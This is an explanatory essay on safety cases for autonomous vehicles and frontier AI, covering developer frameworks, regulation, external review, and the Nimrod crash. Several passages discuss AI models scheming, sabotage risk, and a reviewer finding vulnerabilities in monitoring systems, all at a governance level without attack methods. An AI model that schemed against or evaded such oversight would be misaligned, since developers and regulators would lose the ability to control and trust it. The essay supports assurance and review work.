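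One of Jaradat and Punnekkat's contracts takes a failure rate of 4 × 10⁻¹³ per hour from a handbook and allows it to rise to 3.41 × 10⁻¹². Even at that maximum rate, a thousand vehicles running continuously would average one failure in more than 33,000 years. A single failure would therefore be strong evidence that the rate exceeds the limit, but decades without one would not show that the rate is within it.

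Diemert followed the safety case for a prototype ventilator through two releases, using imaginary field data and with himself as the only assessor. In the scenario, hospitals use 100 ventilators half the time. After 108,000 hours of use, they report one memory error. That is a rate of 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which exceeds the warning threshold of 10⁻⁶. Belief in the top claim falls from "high" to "skeptical", and the developers advise clinicians to stop using the ventilator or restart it every 24 hours.

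The developers then fix the software. Belief returns to "high" only when they supply all the updated evidence. Without the system test report, for example, the method rejects the top claim. After the second release, a voltage fault leads to another suspension. The assessment took Diemert about four hours, but it covered a version of the argument about a third the size of the original.

The warning threshold is so strict that a single memory error in the first two years would exceed it. Resetting the error count after the fix is more questionable. The error rate as of the last report before the fix was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Even if the fix had done nothing, there would be a 51% chance of no memory errors in the 54,000 hours before the next report, so an error-free report is weak evidence that the fix worked.

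### Choosing among conditions argued in advance

If a car's lidar fails during a drive, nobody has time to revise the safety case. Engineers can instead prepare arguments for several sets of conditions in advance and have the car select the one that applies. Conditional safety certificates, which Diemert attributes to Schneider and colleagues, work this way. Each component's certificate lists what the component requires from the others and what it guarantees if those requirements are met. When a component joins or leaves the system, software works out which guarantees still hold.

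For the braking system, the options could look like this:

| Conditions | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Camera and lidar working, dry road | Emergency braking up to 80 km/h |
| Camera and lidar working, wet road | Emergency braking up to 50 km/h |
| Lidar failed, dry road, daylight | Emergency braking up to 50 km/h |
| Anything else | None, and the car warns the driver |

Before selling the car, the engineers must support each guarantee under its own conditions and show that the car detects those conditions quickly enough. If the car takes ten seconds to detect rain at 80 km/h, it travels 222 metres relying on a guarantee that holds only on dry roads. The engineers must also show that the switch between guarantees is safe, since a driver who suddenly loses protection at 80 km/h needs time to slow down.

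*CUBICS* (2026) notes that it can be uncertain whether the current situation counts as rain or night, so the car may also be unable to determine which row applies. To be cautious, it would then use the weakest guarantee among the rows that might apply.

Diemert also describes ENTRUST, a method by Calinescu and colleagues that produces new evidence during operation. Engineers leave gaps in the safety case, and the system fills them by running formal verification each time it changes its configuration. This can work for properties that a program can verify at runtime, but the car has no formal definition of a pedestrian to verify its camera network against.

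### When the document is current but the argument is wrong

Suppose software repeats the camera tests every night and puts the latest miss rate into the safety case. The carmaker then starts selling the car in the rainy city. If the car still uses the original network, the safety case still shows a miss rate of 0.15%, although the actual rate in that city is about 1.1%. All the evidence is up to date, but the claim that the test images resemble the roads is now false.

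Human reviewers can miss this too. Diemert describes a rail project, safe.trAIn, in which software adds new test results to the safety case and an independent authority assesses every version, concentrating on the latest changes. In the braking example, the authority might not look at the claim about the roads, because nobody has edited it. A long series of passed tests may also encourage confirmation bias, which Diemert says may have contributed to the crash of a Nimrod aircraft in 2006.

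Updating a safety case by hand has its own risks. *OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) states that the effort of maintaining a case can deter developers or leave them with a poorly managed one that creates false confidence. Software is better at noticing that a test report is out of date, and it can check some of the reasoning if engineers give it something to measure. For example, it could compare how often rainy nights appear in the test images and in real driving, and alert the engineers when the two diverge. This check would have caught the problem in the rainy city, but only because someone had thought to record the weather.

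The carmaker can also test its review process by planting errors in a copy of the safety case, such as limiting a camera module's context to daylight. If the software accepts the altered copy and no reviewer objects, the carmaker knows that nobody is checking how the arguments fit together.

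## Who reviews AI safety cases and what decisions they support

The developer of an advanced AI model usually writes the safety argument, chooses who may check it and makes the decision that depends on it. Some developers now let outsiders examine their evidence, but few rules require a safety case.

### What companies, laws and standards require

UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a full safety case, with claims about the whole vehicle in its setting, an argument, evidence and an independent assessment. Compliance is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

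Among AI developers, Google DeepMind has the clearest rule about when a model needs a safety case. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires one once a model reaches a "critical capability level", such as giving substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks. The framework defines a safety case as "an assessable argument" that the developer has reduced the severe risks linked to that capability to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before DeepMind releases the model. For models that greatly speed up AI research, the body must also accept the remaining risk before high-risk uses inside Google.

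DeepMind considers a model's risk acceptable without a safety case if the model is below the thresholds. But the claim that a model cannot do serious harm also needs an argument, because if the tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody writes the safety case that might have exposed the mistake.

DeepMind may also judge a risk acceptable partly because rival models have the same ability and weaker safeguards. This makes sense for a single release, since an attacker could use the rival model instead. But if every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others' weak safeguards to justify keeping its own weak.

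In the process Google DeepMind (2025) described, the governance body reviewed the safety case itself and had to approve it before general release. In the 2026 version, the safety case only supplements a broader assessment of the remaining risk. The framework does not name the governance body or its members. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the new governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

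Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports, which contain comparable arguments. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the February 2026 report about catastrophic risk from models that automate research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credits the August report with disclosing alarming information that Anthropic could have withheld. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, which an internal advisory group reviews before the company's leaders decide.

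The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting each model's risks and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. With some exceptions, they must also bring in independent evaluators. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is mainly about disclosure. As enacted in 2025, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

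| Source | What the developer produces | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | A safety case for the whole vehicle | Safety case |
| Google DeepMind | A safety case once a model reaches a critical capability level | Safety case, but only for listed severe risks |
| Anthropic | Periodic Risk Reports | Comparable report |
| OpenAI | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Comparable report |
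| EU code | A report that justifies accepting the model's risks | Comparable report |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Neither |

The EU code is closer than California's law to requiring a safety case, because under it developers must explain why a particular model is safe enough. In California, a developer can comply just by describing its procedures and summarising its results. But the EU code lets developers make their argument in ordinary prose, where a missing step is easy to overlook.

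### What outside reviewers need

Six reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. The case covered "internal deployment" but did not describe which teams would use the model or how anyone would oversee them. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs products such as Android and Search, so these details greatly affect how much harm is possible.

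DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case either, so the reviewers supplied a definition that included losses above $1 billion. They looked for counterexamples to a central premise, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. One was a faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. This is a strong counterexample because a single accepted change did the damage without any skilled deception. Another was a software error in 2012 that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, though that is less than half the reviewers' threshold.

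A reviewer therefore needs a description of the system, its setting and the decision at stake, as well as the evidence. Some evidence will be confidential. The reviewers recommend that developers disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outsiders.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided an unredacted version of its argument about Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also draws on a draft of an internal review and on answers to more than two dozen questions. In a separate exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities that someone who had only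 read a report about those systems would probably have missed.

Anthropic expanded this access in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower publishing rights. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each assess an agreed part of its work. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

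Redactions do less damage if reviewers tell readers whether the missing information matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. A long delay can be worse than a redaction, because a review that arrives after a model's release cannot inform the decision to release it.

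Developers and reviewers also need a rule for doubts that remain open. For safety-critical systems, DeepMind's reviewers would allow an open defeater only if someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk it leaves. DeepMind listed several defeaters to its own case and still expected the case to hold in the near future. But it did not estimate the risks or explain why they were acceptable, so under this rule the case could not support deployment. The rule does not specify who may accept a risk. When a developer accepts a risk of catastrophe, other people bear most of it, which is a good reason to give a regulator the final decision.

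Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) names them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Reuters reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before the standards exist. The accord behind these promises is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

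Auditing a company's controls differs from reviewing a safety case. An auditor can confirm that the company ran every test its procedures require, even if a dangerous model would probably pass them all.

Government reviewers may not be independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US government's AI safety centre, which is meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

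### RobotCorp inherits an argument

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* examines what happens when a company builds its own safety case on a model developer's. RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work beside people, wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots. Its safety team, played by four researchers, starts from DeepMind's argument about scheming.

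DeepMind's argument transfers badly to RobotCorp because it was about use inside Google and assumed Google's oversight, which RobotCorp doesn't get with the model. The argument therefore depends on the controls around the model, although it was supposed to be about what the model cannot do.

RobotCorp's top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss of more than $10 million. The team divides the 1 in 10,000 among three sources of harm:

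- human malice, 1 in 20,000;
- mistakes by the agent, 1 in 40,000;
- scheming by the agent, 1 in 40,000.

These limits add up to 1 in 10,000, but the next step divides the risk incorrectly. A scheming agent could cause harm through the robots' code or through RobotCorp's other systems, such as its finance software. The claim about the robots' code uses the whole 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for the other systems. The time periods also conflict, because the top claim covers harm over three months while the definition of harm covers the lifetime of every product that contains the agent's code.

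The team's table of defeaters has 18 entries. Four concern the controls, eleven concern the claim that the model cannot scheme, and three concern the structure of the case. The team has resolved only one, by replacing the assumption it attacked. One of the structural defeaters is that the 1 in 10,000 figure has no derivation.

The team rates this defeater as moderate, which seems too low. Every later limit and the share of harmful code changes that reviewers must catch depend on that figure. A derivation could start from how often robots with human-written code injure people, or from how many companies are likely to use such agents. If a thousand companies each had a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing unacceptable harm every three months, one of them would cause it about every two and a half years.

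The team could not justify deployment, so it now uses the safety case to support a project review, at which a manager decides whether to keep paying for controls and evidence. An unfinished safety case suits this purpose because it identifies the evidence RobotCorp would need before deployment, such as trials in which testers plant harmful code. The manager would also need to know how the cost of this work compares with its expected benefit, but the team did not make that comparison.

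The manager also has to understand the argument. The team designed tests for this, such as explaining the case unaided or finding an error that an expert has planted in it, but nobody took them during the trial. AI developers could make the buyer's work easier by publishing a safety case for the model as a component that states the conditions under which its claims hold. Suppliers in other safety-critical industries already do something similar.

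### The complaint from safety engineers

AI safety researchers often justify safety cases by their long use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this history supports the method only if frontier AI also adopts the practices behind it. They object to the neglect of development records and to defining the relevant harm as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A model that pursues a wrongly specified goal could do a lot of harm below that level, and it is unclear when its flaw would start to count as a hazard.

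The complaint about development applies to DeepMind's framework, which assesses risks throughout development but requires acceptable deployment safeguards only before deployment, not before further development. DeepMind's developers can therefore write the safety case late.

The best reply to this critique comes from Lee and colleagues, although they did not write it as one. They point out that developers discover a model's abilities only after training it. A developer could document every training decision and still not know whether the model can carry out a cyberattack. Testing the finished product therefore has to matter more in AI than in aviation.

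This reply justifies emphasizing testing but not neglecting development records. For example, a record of what developers removed from the training data can help a reviewer judge whether a model failed a weapons test because it lacks the knowledge or because the testers prompted it poorly.

Feakins and colleagues' proposals also have gaps. Their sample argument covers only two hazards, a model that deceives its developers about its goals and a model that helps people build weapons of mass destruction. Its evidence comes from existing research rather than a single development project, so the argument does not show that their approach would work for a real model.

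They also discuss a model with a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, a harm so severe that it seems infinite. They suggest that the principle of making risks "as low as reasonably practicable" eases the problem, because a developer may stop when the cost of further safety measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability would justify any finite cost, so the principle would never allow the developer to stop.

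### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

Feakins and colleagues warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case only confirms what its authors already believe. A well-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes on behalf of the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

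BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod shortly before the accident. Haddon-Cave found that the safety case missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, and that a careful analysis would have revealed it. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a way to document its safety. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without checking it properly.

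Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence than it seemed, because an aircraft with a rare fire hazard can also fly for decades without a fire. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it treated a year without a disaster as proof of safety and wrote its safety argument to fit that conclusion. Hiring an auditor would not help if the auditor approved the argument the way QinetiQ did.

Haddon-Cave recommended replacing safety cases with "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea. A new name would probably have changed little, since people who are sure an aircraft is safe can also write a complacent risk case.

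### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

The Nimrod accident does not show how many accidents other safety cases have prevented. The best-known evidence in favour of safety cases is the fall in offshore accidents after the Piper Alpha disaster, but it has no comparison group. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson complained that most papers on safety cases offer opinions or instructions instead of data on whether safety cases work.

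Data on major accidents accumulate slowly. Suppose safety cases halve the rate of an accident that would otherwise happen once every ten years. Over 50 years, an industry would have on average five such accidents without safety cases and two or three with them, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Minor accidents are common enough to study, especially where regulators introduced safety cases at different times in different places, but a method that prevents falls and burns may do little to prevent explosions.

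For AI, researchers could at least measure whether safety cases help people find mistakes. They could plant the same flaws in a structured safety case and in an ordinary report with the same evidence, give each to different reviewers, and count how many each group finds. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found serious gaps, but nobody gave a second team an ordinary report for comparison. The review shows that outside review is useful, but not that the safety case format made the gaps easier to find.
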